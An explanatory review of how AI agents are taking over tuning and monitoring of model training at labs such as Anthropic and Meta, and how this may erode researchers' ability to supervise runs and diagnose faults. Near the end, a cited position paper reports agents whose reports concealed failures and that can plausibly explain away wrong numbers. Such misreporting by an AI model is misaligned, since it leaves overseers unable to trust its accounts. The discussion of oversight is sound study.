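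In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, respondents said that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic's training-speed test comes closer to tuning. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The test also measures how fast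 the code runs, not how well the model chooses a learning rate or spots a failing run. The article counts overseeing training as part of engineering but gives no separate figure for it.

METR, an outside evaluator, checked some of this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using about fifteen interviews and eleven weeks of access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR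 also published no figures for separate stages of training, so its assessment supports the claim that agents do a lot of the work at Anthropic but doesn't show how much of that work is tuning or watching.

### Agents that tune Meta's search suggestions

A team at Meta has published a much fuller record. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that improved the model that ranks suggested searches on a large platform. It is a recommendation model, not a language model, but its training runs are substantial, typically using 64 GPUs for about three and a half hours.

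In each round, one call to Claude Opus 4.8 gathered ideas, a second picked seven changes, and seven more wrote the code. The system then trained the seven variants in parallel with a variance probe, an extra run that showed how much results differ by chance. It kept a variant only if its loss was at least 0.0005 below the probe's, which screens out many of the lucky wins that a plain keep-or-revert loop would keep. In 31 days the agents completed 1,097 candidate runs and kept 325. Another 2,798 attempts failed or needed a retry, nearly all because of temporary infrastructure faults, and the system resubmitted such jobs automatically.

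The loss fell from 0.661 to 0.639. The two largest gains came from lowering one setting in the loss function and, later, from removing that setting and raising another. But the agents also added several mechanisms that the team had never tried. In a live test, people who got the new model searched 0.23% more, give or take 0.15 percentage points.

Engineers did not have to approve each run, but they intervened at several points while the team developed the system:

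- The first version of the agents optimised a measure that rewarded easy predictions, such as a user looking for a page they always visit. Its wins did not reliably carry over to real use. Engineers diagnosed this and replaced the measure.
- The same version failed eight times out of eight at tuning the optimizer, until an engineer pointed it towards the architecture instead.
- When progress stalled, engineers supplied ideas of their own. They also shortened the warmup from 300,000 to 200,000 steps to keep the models fit for deployment.

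The improved model was also slower to show its suggestions on screen. The agents had been optimising only prediction quality, so people were left to weigh that against speed.

Li and colleagues conclude that the engineer's role shifts from testing hypotheses to directing research, and that this requires deeper expertise than before. Their own interventions support this to some extent, since they needed to know the product and its users to see that the first measure was wrong. But they offer the argument as a reflection at the end of the paper, and they did not measure anyone's expertise. Their engineers had presumably gained their own expertise by running experiments themselves.

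### What agent spending buys on the NanoGPT speedrun

The case that agents are still poor value comes mainly from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 processors in the least time. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In July 2026 METR used the contest to estimate what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. If $a(x)$ is the percentage improvement that an agent achieves with $x$ dollars, and people need about \$2,500 for each 1%, the horizon is the point $x^*$ where

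$$a(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{2500}$$

METR based the \$2,500 figure on interviews with two prolific contributors and on a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record. Both gave estimates of roughly 16 hours of work per 1%, which METR priced at \$150 an hour.

METR gave six models up to \$10,000 each, starting from the record of March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains were noise and disappeared when METR reran their solutions. Opus 4.8 made a real gain of about 1.5%, with a horizon of \$3,300, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of \$2,300. At METR's rate for people, \$10,000 would have bought a 4% gain.

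These horizons are rough estimates. If a 1% gain costs a person \$1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 shrinks to \$120, and if it costs \$10,000, the horizon grows to \$14,400. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. It tested agents working alone, but a researcher working with an agent is closer to how labs use them, and the two together might do much better than either alone.

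GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, largely permutations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas fit to merge, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some were brittle tricks, such as stopping as soon as the loss reached the target. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the step times in its training logs. One human contributor, by contrast, usually started by looking through the model's weights for something odd, such as a weight that had gone to zero, and only then formed a hypothesis.

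METR's July figures probably understate what agents can do now, because newer models perform better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the contest limited to the optimizer. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. However, none of the 18 models reached the record, and catching up with a record is a different task from improving on it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

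Agents do less well on tasks that call for judgement, and METR included some of these in its November tests. In one of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Early evidence from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, also suggests that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development, as Owen reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

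### What people still do by hand

People have most clearly kept the task of choosing the goal. Meta's engineers set the objective, reviewed the final model and ran the live test. In April 2026, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In 800 hours of combined working time, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

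Anthropic also says people are still better at deciding which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. It tested something close to this using 129 moments from real research sessions, some involving training runs that kept crashing, when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged that step better than the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. So agents can often correct a researcher's mistakes, but a lab that always followed the agent would also discard many good decisions.

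It is harder to establish who watches the largest pretraining runs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training at Anthropic, though researchers there saw signs that it soon might. The K2-Horizon team still left the hardest restarts to its engineers. On a small scale, agents have also begun to intervene during training. In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), the company doubleAI says that it put an agent inside a training run, where the agent reads the network's internal state, works out what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, objective or architecture while training continues.

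None of these companies reports how many hours its researchers still spend looking at curves or how often they overrule an agent that is watching a run. Code counts and experiment counts can't substitute for these figures, because they would be the same whether a researcher studied every run an agent launched or read only the agent's summaries.

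## Why might handing over the tuning weaken the people who supervise it?

When a company automates a process, the people who remain tend to get the tasks that were too hard to automate, and they lose the everyday practice that made them good at those tasks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Applying it to AI researchers is an analogy, but reports by teams that train models allow a partial test. They suggest that handing over the tuning does little harm to a lab's ability to react quickly when a run fails, but could do more harm to its ability to work out why.

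Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they still need operators to watch the automatic system, step in when it fails, and do whatever the designers could not automate. This work demands more skill than the old job did, because operators take over only when something is already wrong. The K2-Horizon team divided the work similarly. Software restarted the run after an ordinary spike, and an engineer handled the spike that had come back forty times.

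### What a supervisor loses

Experienced plant operators move a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while beginners overshoot and send it swinging around the target. Bainbridge wrote that the "refinements of gain and timing" (how strongly to act, and when) are the first parts of this skill to suffer when operators stop using it. An operator who has only watched for years may therefore be a beginner again. If the process starts to swing after he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his action.

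The closest counterpart to manual control in a training run is the kind of decision OPT-175B's engineers made after a divergence, when they chose how far to lower the learning rate and how far back to restart. If someone out of practice lowers the rate too little and the loss diverges again, they have the same difficulty as Bainbridge's operator, because the rate may still be too high or the fault may lie in the data. But nobody steers a training run by hand from second to second, and choosing a learning rate takes thought rather than reflexes, so Bainbridge's claims about knowledge apply better here than her claims about physical skill.

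Operators can work out how to handle an unfamiliar situation only if they know how the process behaves, and people recall such knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. Bainbridge also held that people develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and that operators taught it in a classroom without practical exercises would understand and remember little of it.

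Tuning supplies that feedback. A researcher who doubles the learning rate has some expectation of what the curve will do and soon finds out whether it was right. When Meta's agents completed 1,097 candidate runs in a month, the engineers could read the results but had not needed to predict them. Bainbridge speculated that a very clear display might teach operators less than a poor one, because memory research suggested that people remember best what they have had to work out. An agent's tidy summary of a run could have the same drawback.

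A supervisor also needs to know what the process is doing now. Operators keep in mind the results of their recent predictions and decisions, rather than raw readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A large training run also has a history to keep track of. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a production job that ran in 28 separate stretches over ten days, because machines failed and because engineers kept changing the code and the training settings. If such a job fails just after a code update, it is hard to tell whether the new code or the hardware caused the failure. Someone who had followed each change would have fewer possible causes to consider.

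People can lack this knowledge of the current state without having lost any skill. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of programmers who used AI assistants. In one study, participants said they could not use their intuition about where a bug might be because they had not written the code. Some ended up rewriting or abandoning it. They presumably still had that intuition for their own code. Researchers may likewise be worse at judging an agent's runs than their own, even before their skills have had time to fade.

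Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that monitoring has to be left to automatic alarms, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She then asked who would notice if an alarm stopped working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. AI labs already use automatic alarms, but they face the same question. At around step 72,200 of its 32-billion-parameter run, Marin added a filter that clipped unusually large updates, then accidentally switched it off for a few thousand steps between about 74,000 and 80,000. The team thinks this may have contributed to the worse instability that followed. This is a single incident, and the filter was a safeguard rather than an alarm, but the team was already worried about the run and had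 added extra instrumentation.

Finally, a supervisor has to know what correct behaviour looks like. This is harder when the right values change over time, as in batch manufacturing, where each variable has to follow a particular path. A training run resembles such a batch, since its loss, gradient norm and learning rate all change along the way.

Bainbridge asked on what grounds a person can overrule a computer that a company installed because it makes better decisions than people do. She called this "an impossible task". In training, a lab can often check an agent's decisions by testing the results. Karpathy, for example, could apply the agent's 20 changes to a larger model and measure the time saved, rather than judge each one by eye. Bainbridge's objection still holds for choices that a lab can't afford to test, such as whether a setting that looks good on a small model will stay safe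 through a month-long run.

### When automatic correction hides a fault

An automatic controller can make a failure harder to see by correcting for it, which Bainbridge called "camouflage". Because the controller counteracts each change, the trend isn't visible until it is too large to control.

Strauch's 2017 review, which borrowed her title, *Ironies of Automation*, describes an accident that fits this closely. A Boeing 747-SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side, and the autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder the other way. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The pilots regained control only after the forces of the dive had pulled the landing gear out of its housing, which slowed the plane. They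 landed safely, but investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring the instruments.

Gradient clipping is the most obvious place to look for camouflage in training. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a cap $c$, the program shortens it to length $c$ before the optimizer uses it:

$$g' = g \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the cap is 0.2 and the gradient norm slowly rises from 0.2 to 2.0. A plot of the clipped norm would stay flat at 0.2, while a plot of the original norm would show a tenfold increase. Whether clipping hides the fault depends on which norm the team records. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, returns the original norm, which fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic controllers should also monitor what they control for unusual movements.

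A cap can also be too loose to hide or prevent much. Marin's gradient norm was usually about 0.2, but the cap was the standard 1.0 until step 56,400, so a gradient four times the normal size was not clipped. According to *AdaGC* (2025), the best cap typically falls as training goes on, so a fixed cap is likely to let too much through later. An outlier that gets through also enters the optimizer's running averages and distorts later updates.

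Marin's experience supports a weaker form of the camouflage argument. Its countermeasures only softened the spikes, so the team could see throughout that something was wrong. Even so, nearly 24,000 steps passed between the first countermeasure and the architecture change that fixed the problem. The milder spikes may have made it easier to continue, but the team also had a good reason to do so, because the run was well ahead of their earlier models for the same amount of computation.

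Skipping data can also leave the cause of a spike in place. *ZClip* (2025) describes a 540-billion-parameter model whose loss spiked more than 20 times during training. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches. Skipping works if the cause is an unusual batch, but if the cause lies in the model itself, the run continues only until the next spike, as Marin found when it tried skipping the step that had set off its Bad Spike. A team that looks at each spike separately could miss a persistent fault that it would have reason to suspect if it counted its skips.

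Automatic restarts can get a failed training run going again without anyone learning the cause, and ByteDance accepts this deliberately. Its system isolates suspect machines "rather than chasing exact root causes", because thousands of idle processors cost more than a few wrongly removed machines. Across 19 large jobs, Wan and colleagues found that removing a machine flagged by a live check resolved about 33% of failures. Restarting after all tests came back clean resolved another 23%, and undoing a recent code change resolved 9%. In one case, the system removed six machines at once and training resumed. Engineers then tested those machines in the background for several days and found defective processor cores in two. A lab can therefore restart first and still learn the cause, as long as someone investigates afterwards.

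For the 23%, the system treats the fault as temporary. That is reasonable for a brief network dropout, but a rare software bug could be classified the same way. The system's alarms on the training curves are also coarse. Wan and colleagues give the example of an alarm for a fivefold rise in the loss. A loss of 2 would have to reach 10 to trigger it, which is close to the 11.5 of a model that guesses at random among 100,000 tokens. Such an alarm can catch a broken run, but someone or something else has to notice a run that is working but going badly.

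### Riding on skills that people learned by hand

In 1983 former manual operators were supervising most of the new automated plants. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A system like this looks safer to the company than it is, because it works well while the people who learned the old way are still there.

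AI labs are probably in the same position now. Karpathy learned to tune models by hand long before he let an agent do it, and Meta's engineers presumably did too. The agents' successes in 2026 therefore came under supervisors who had once done the work themselves, and are weak evidence of how the same agents would do under people who never had.

Automation can also hide a person's lack of skill. Strauch gives the example of a captain whose turboprop crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. He had failed two flight examinations, partly because of trouble with instrument approaches, and passed each on the second attempt. After that, he usually let the autopilot fly those approaches. The pilot still had to control the speed by hand on this type of aircraft, which he had managed in clear weather. On the approach to Columbus, in cloud and snow, he concentrated on the flight path and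 let the speed fall until the plane stalled. A researcher whose agents produce good runs could have a similar weakness that the results would not reveal.

A lab may let this happen without anyone being careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses both an automatic checker and human experts to find errors, and decides how much to spend on keeping the experts in practice. A better checker leaves fewer errors for the experts to catch, so extra skill is less useful while the checker works, and the organisation spends less on maintaining it. In the paper's numerical illustration, a better checker raised the share of errors caught in normal operation from 86.8% to 99.3%. But the organisation then stopped all routine practice, and when the checker first failed, its people caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0%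 under the weaker checker.

The decision makers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because it lowers their expected costs. They can't rely on training people after the checker fails, because training takes time. Suppose that new skill takes four periods to become useful, and that a tenth of the existing skill disappears in each period. The stock then shrinks three times before any help arrives, so an organisation that always needs one unit of skill has to start with

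$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.37$$

units. These figures follow from the assumptions that Gan and Gan chose, and they measured none of them in a real organisation. The main result also depends on human skill adding something while the checker works. If people mattered only when it failed, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable.

### A training run can wait

Bainbridge thought some processes did not need a skilled operator ready to take over. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. The hard cases were processes that must keep running while someone stabilises them, such as flying an aircraft. She ended her paper by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

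Most training runs are on the easy side of this division. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. Many faults take hours or days to develop, and when a run breaks down within a few steps, the team can return to the last good checkpoint and lose little work. An engineer can usually take half an hour to understand the state of a run, so the irony that an operator must act fastest when he is least prepared matters little here.

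Cheap pauses also make up for some lost skill, because a less skilled person can afford to be more suspicious. In the standard model of signal detection, which Gan and Gan use, the share of faults that a person catches depends on how many false alarms they are allowed:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{share caught}) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate}) + d$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $d$ measures how well the person can tell a fault from normal behaviour. The people in Gan and Gan's example who caught 21.5% of errors had a $d$ of about 0.86 and raised false alarms 5% of the time. If the organisation tolerated false alarms 20% of the time, the same people would catch 50.6%. A lab can tolerate more false alarms than an airline can, because pilots can't shut down an engine at every doubt. Pausing a training run for ten minutes every day without good reason would lose only 0.7%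 of the lab's time.

Long pauses are more expensive. Holding 10,000 processors idle for eight hours while somebody looks for a cause wastes 80,000 processor-hours, and ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find machines that were silently computing wrong results. Teams are therefore under financial pressure to restart before anyone understands the fault, though they don't face the physical danger that pilots do in a falling aircraft.

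Engineers can also replay a run, which plant operators cannot do with a chemical reaction. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), the same random seed, data files and mixture weights (how much of each batch comes from each source) give every processor the same batches in every run. Engineers can therefore go back to a checkpoint and repeat the steps before a spike with one thing changed, which gives them some of the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential. But this works only if the team has kept everything else fixed. Argonne's engineers warn that the batches no longer match if the data is collected again, and that any of the 46 updates they took in seven weeks from the original developers of their training software could have changed the random numbers. ByteDance's engineers also found that some hardware faults cannot be reproduced on demand.

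None of this helps until somebody suspects a fault, and a pause then helps only if the lab has someone who can diagnose it correctly. Strauch's account of an oil pipeline that burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 shows how little extra time may achieve. Alarms went off almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, hundreds of miles away. For more than 17 hours, the operators believed the alarms came from a gap in the flow of oil, which can form where a pipeline crosses hills. They restarted the pumps twice to close the gap, which pushed more oil out through the break. The supervisors they consulted agreed with the wrong diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons escaped before a company employee at the site told them what had happened.

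The operators had shut the pipeline down and had plenty of time, but they didn't recognise the problem. A lab that mistakes corrupted data for an unlucky spike could likewise restart its run again and again. The harm would be far smaller than in the pipeline case, because the lab can discard everything after the last good checkpoint. But it would only know to do that once somebody doubted the first explanation.

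### How the argument has aged

Strauch, a retired investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded that the ironies of automation were still unresolved after more than three decades. Some of the evidence comes from accidents in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which crews left their landing speed to an automatic throttle and failed to notice that the speed had become unsafe. The airline in the 2013 accident had told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

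Strauch chose these accidents to illustrate the argument, so they can't show how often the problems it describes cause harm. It is also unclear how much lost skill contributed to them, compared with poor attention or confusing design. In the 2013 accident, for example, the throttle had changed modes with only a small visual cue, and the manufacturer had not told airlines that this could happen.

Airline safety has also improved overall. Two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States in 1983, but when Strauch wrote, the two most recent fatal airline accidents dated from 2009 and 2013. He credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight, better training, and systems that warn pilots of mountains, storms and other aircraft. Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this improvement because it concerns the failures that remain and the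 people who have to deal with them. Agents could similarly reduce the number of failed runs while making researchers worse at diagnosing the few that still fail.

Another criticism of the field, made by Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, is that engineers treat variation in how people work as a defect to control, when systems often function only because people adapt. In one of their examples, anaesthetists' new monitors did not show rapid changes in blood pressure clearly enough. The staff worked out an elaborate way to reconfigure the display before every operation, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. No designer had planned this, and a list of the staff's official tasks would have left it out.

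Hollnagel and Dekker add that Bainbridge did not explicitly address what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work. This may be the most useful addition for AI labs. Bainbridge had remarked that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at to control the plant. Similarly, a researcher choosing a learning rate has to look at the loss curve and may notice something unrelated, such as a fault in the data. If an agent makes the choice instead, the lab also loses this check for other problems, which nobody was ever assigned to do.

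Their case for human adaptability needs some qualification. Marin saved its run by adding QK-Norm halfway through, which no procedure called for, but people had also chosen to leave it out. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a machine as a fixed set of states and rules that can handle only the inputs its designers foresaw. That description fits an autopilot better than an agent that reads logs, forms a hypothesis and rewrites the code, so people are no longer the only part of the system that can improvise.

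Supervisors of agents also face a difficulty that Bainbridge's operators did not, because much of what they know about an agent's work comes from the agent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents gradually wears down the abilities it requires. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, as well as cases in which agents' reports concealed failures. Unlike a faulty gauge in a chemical plant, an agent can give a convincing explanation of why a wrong number is normal. This is a position paper, and most of its evidence comes from programming, writing and other office work, so it gives labs a reason to test their own researchers but offers no estimate of what they would find.

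## Why are faults in machine-learning pipelines hard to see from outside?

Faults in a machine-learning pipeline are hard to see from outside because its parts depend on one another in ways the code doesn't show, and because a model usually learns something even when part of the pipeline is broken. People who tuned the pipeline by hand often know about these dependencies, which is one reason to worry when agents do the tuning instead. But people tuning by hand have also missed faults for months, and an agent system found one of them. The evidence on training comes from engineers' accounts and contests with small models. The largest measurements come from ordinary software and apply only partly to training.

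### Debt that the code does not show

Programmers call it technical debt when a shortcut saves time now but makes later changes harder. Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning adds its own kinds of debt, because data as well as code determines how a system behaves. Programmers have tools that list dependencies between pieces of code, but comparable tools for data are much rarer. The paper draws on experience at Google and contains no measurements. It predates today's language models, but most of its categories fit their training well.

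Entanglement means the parts of a system affect one another so much that nobody can improve one in isolation. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and include hyperparameters in it. For example, by the usual rule of thumb, a team that cuts its batch size to a quarter should also halve the learning rate. If the team leaves the rate unchanged and the loss gets worse, it may wrongly blame the smaller batch.

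An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Suppose one team trains a classifier that scores web pages for quality, and another team, without telling the first, uses those scores to pick fine-tuning examples. When the first team improves its classifier, the second team's model changes too, even though that team has changed nothing.

In a feedback loop, a model influences the data it later learns from. Reinforcement learning does this by design. Loops that run through the outside world are harder to spot, for example when people post a chatbot's answers online and another company collects them for pretraining.

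Glue code connects general-purpose packages to each other, and Sculley and colleagues estimate that it can make up 95% or more of a mature system. In training, for example, glue code converts checkpoints into the format that the testing software needs. If the conversion has a bug, a good model scores badly and the training run seems to be at fault. Glue code for preparing data can also grow, one step at a time, into a "pipeline jungle" of tangled scraping, filtering, mixing and shuffling steps. This makes it easy to overlook problems such as the test questions that ended up in Marin's training data.

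Configuration debt builds up in a system's settings. A mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of code, and any line can contain a mistake, yet Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought. Forgather's *H.P. Lovecraft fine-tunes* documents a typical case from a small open-source training project. The developers fine-tuned models on Lovecraft's stories and set the block length to 16,384 tokens. The program accepted the setting and the configuration displayed it, but a template never passed it to the code that split the text, so that code used its default of 4,096.

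The finished models' loss on a long story spiked every 4,096 tokens. The developers noticed this and spent months testing explanations. One theory was that the model's way of encoding word positions resonated at that length, but varying the relevant constant over a hundredfold range did not change the spacing of the spikes. They also found another setting that did nothing because the code looked it up under the wrong name. Finally, a print statement in the text-cutting code showed the number 4,096. The developers' knowledge of how models work had led them to sophisticated theories, but the cause was that the intended value had never reached this code.

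### What the person who tuned it remembers

Sculley and colleagues give examples of what someone has to know to change a configuration safely: one input was logged incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, another does not exist before 7 October, and training jobs that use a third need extra memory. Similarly, someone might remember that a training pipeline's learning rate is low only because an earlier data mixture was unstable. If nobody has written this down, the next person can't tell from the number that it depends on anything else.

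Such knowledge is tacit in Collins's broad sense, since it includes details that an expert doesn't realise need mentioning. Unlike a feel for training curves, it concerns one system, so it loses its value when the lab replaces that system, and much of it could be written down. A lab can lose it when an employee leaves, whether or not agents do any tuning.

Agents may still make the problem worse. Sculley and colleagues thought that glue code and pipeline jungles arose partly because companies separated research from engineering, and they recommended having the same team, and often the same person, do both. A researcher who chooses goals while an agent edits the pipeline recreates that separation. Fast progress would not show the arrangement is safe, because the full effects of technical debt appear only later. One better test they suggest is how quickly a new team member can get up to speed.

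### Twenty changes that each lowered the loss

Suppose an agent in a loop like Karpathy's autoresearch has kept twenty small changes, each because it lowered the same validation loss (the loss on held-out text). Write $L(S)$ for the loss with a set $S$ of changes in place. The log records how much change $k$ helped when the agent added it to the earlier ones:

$$g_k = L(\{1,\dots,k-1\}) - L(\{1,\dots,k\})$$

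An engineer who is thinking of undoing the change needs to know how much the loss would rise without it now:

$$r_k = L(\text{all except } k) - L(\text{all})$$

The two numbers are the same if the changes don't interact, but can be very different if they do. The table shows four of the twenty changes, with invented figures.

| Change | Gain in the log | Rise in loss if removed now |
|---|---|---|
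| Add a warmup | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Raise the peak learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Lower the learning rate over a longer final stretch | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Average the parameters over the last steps | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The warmup helped only a little by itself, but it made the higher learning rate possible. Without the warmup, the higher rate would leave the loss 0.005 above where it started, instead of 0.004 below. So removing the change that looks least important in the log would do the most harm. The last two changes overlap, because both reduce noise at the end of training and either one alone gives most of the benefit. An engineer who removed them one at a time would conclude that each was nearly worthless, but removing both would raise the loss by 0.004.

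Now the lab moves to a much larger model, and the loss is worse than expected. The higher learning rate is a plausible cause, since wider models usually need lower rates, but any of the other nineteen changes could also have stopped helping. On the small model, at five minutes per run, the lab could test removing each change on its own in under two hours and every pair in about 16 hours. Testing all $2^{20}$ combinations would take ten years. On a model that takes a month to train, even the twenty single removals are impractical, and results from the small model may not carry over, because the interactions between changes can vary with model size.

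A person who had made the changes by hand might remember adding the warmup because of the higher learning rate. Agents sometimes write such reasons down. Garry's List reproduces the notes from an autoresearch session that kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. In one, the agent wrote that it had halved the batch size to get "more steps". That reason applies only under a five-minute limit, so anyone planning a longer run knows to reconsider the change. Several other notes give only the old and new values.

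Karpathy's own twenty or so changes caused less trouble than the invented ones. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the benefits of his changes added up and carried over to the larger model, so stacked changes need not depend on each other in harmful ways. But going from 12 to 24 layers is a milder test than moving to new data or a model a thousand times larger. The combined gain also doesn't show that every change contributed. Sculley and colleagues warn of the same problem in bundled features, which are groups of inputs that a team tests and adopts together although some do nothing.

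### The window size that compiled code ignored

If careful tuning by many people could prevent configuration debt, it should have done so in the NanoGPT speedrun. METR counted 77 records set by 36 contributors in this contest between May 2024 and March 2026, each with public code that rivals could study.

One of the settings was the window size, the number of earlier tokens the model can use when it processes a token. A small window saves time but gives the model less context. Contributors had long paid attention to this setting. In November 2024, one of them cut the record from 5.03 to 4.66 minutes by changing the window size during training, according to the record list in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*.

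Later, the compiled code silently ignored a window-size setting, and the human contributors missed this for months. A compiler translates a program into a faster form, which can keep using an old value after someone changes the setting. METR doesn't explain why the setting was ignored in this case. Station, an agent system from the company DualverseAI, found the fault. Station also shares credit for record 72, which used a higher minimum learning rate than before and added a stage of training on short sequences.

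The contributors probably missed the fault because nothing looked wrong. The model still reached the target loss and the records kept falling. Anyone who changed the ignored setting would have seen no effect and could reasonably have concluded that the window size didn't matter much. A contributor who strongly expected the step time to change in a particular way might have become suspicious, but apparently nobody did for months. Years of tuning teach people what settings do when they work, which may not help them notice that the code is ignoring one.

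The case is weaker evidence about how good agents are. A person shares the credit for Station's record, and METR does not know how closely people directed the system, how much computing power it used or how many attempts failed. The contest's history also contains only successes, so we can't tell from it how many faults agents overlooked.

Station's design may have helped. Du and Chung (2026) explain in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* that its agents, typically six, choose their own experiments and publish the results in a shared internal literature. In tests of whether Station could rediscover the findings of published papers, it recovered 76% and 70% of them on two tasks that supplied trained models, but only 42% on a task where the agents had to train small networks themselves. On that task, the agents often focused on improving the networks' memory performance and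 gave less attention to how the networks stored and forgot information. Agents that try only to raise a score could easily tune around a setting that has no effect without asking why.

### Do agents add debt or clear it?

Agents can keep far better records than people usually do. After an experiment on a version of the speedrun limited to the optimizer, Prime Intellect released the logs of about 10,000 runs and the agents' working notes (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). But someone still has to find the right entry. When the company asked a monitoring agent for a progress report, it gave 3,027 steps as the best result of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It left out a run already in the logs that had needed only 2,949 steps, because Codex had not yet committed that run to the shared code.

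The agents in this experiment tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents did not understand well how the components interacted, so its staff ran extra rounds that removed one component at a time. The most thorough round, which also retuned some hyperparameters, improved the record by about 20 steps because some components had been harmful.

Three months later, stronger models did much of this clearing themselves. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, reports that the best of 18 models re-tested components after each accepted change and dropped those that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced an earlier record, because a new normalisation step had made them useless. Claude Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. These results are direct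 evidence that tuning changes interact as in the worked example, and that some agents can handle these interactions when tests take little compute. Weaker models gave up on ideas after a single run or mistook their own bugs for evidence that an idea was bad.

For agent-written code in general, the best figures on technical debt come from ordinary software. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code checkers before and after 302,579 changes AI assistants made to public projects. They found 484,366 new problems. About 89% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. The assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added, but introduced more errors and security weaknesses than they fixed. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

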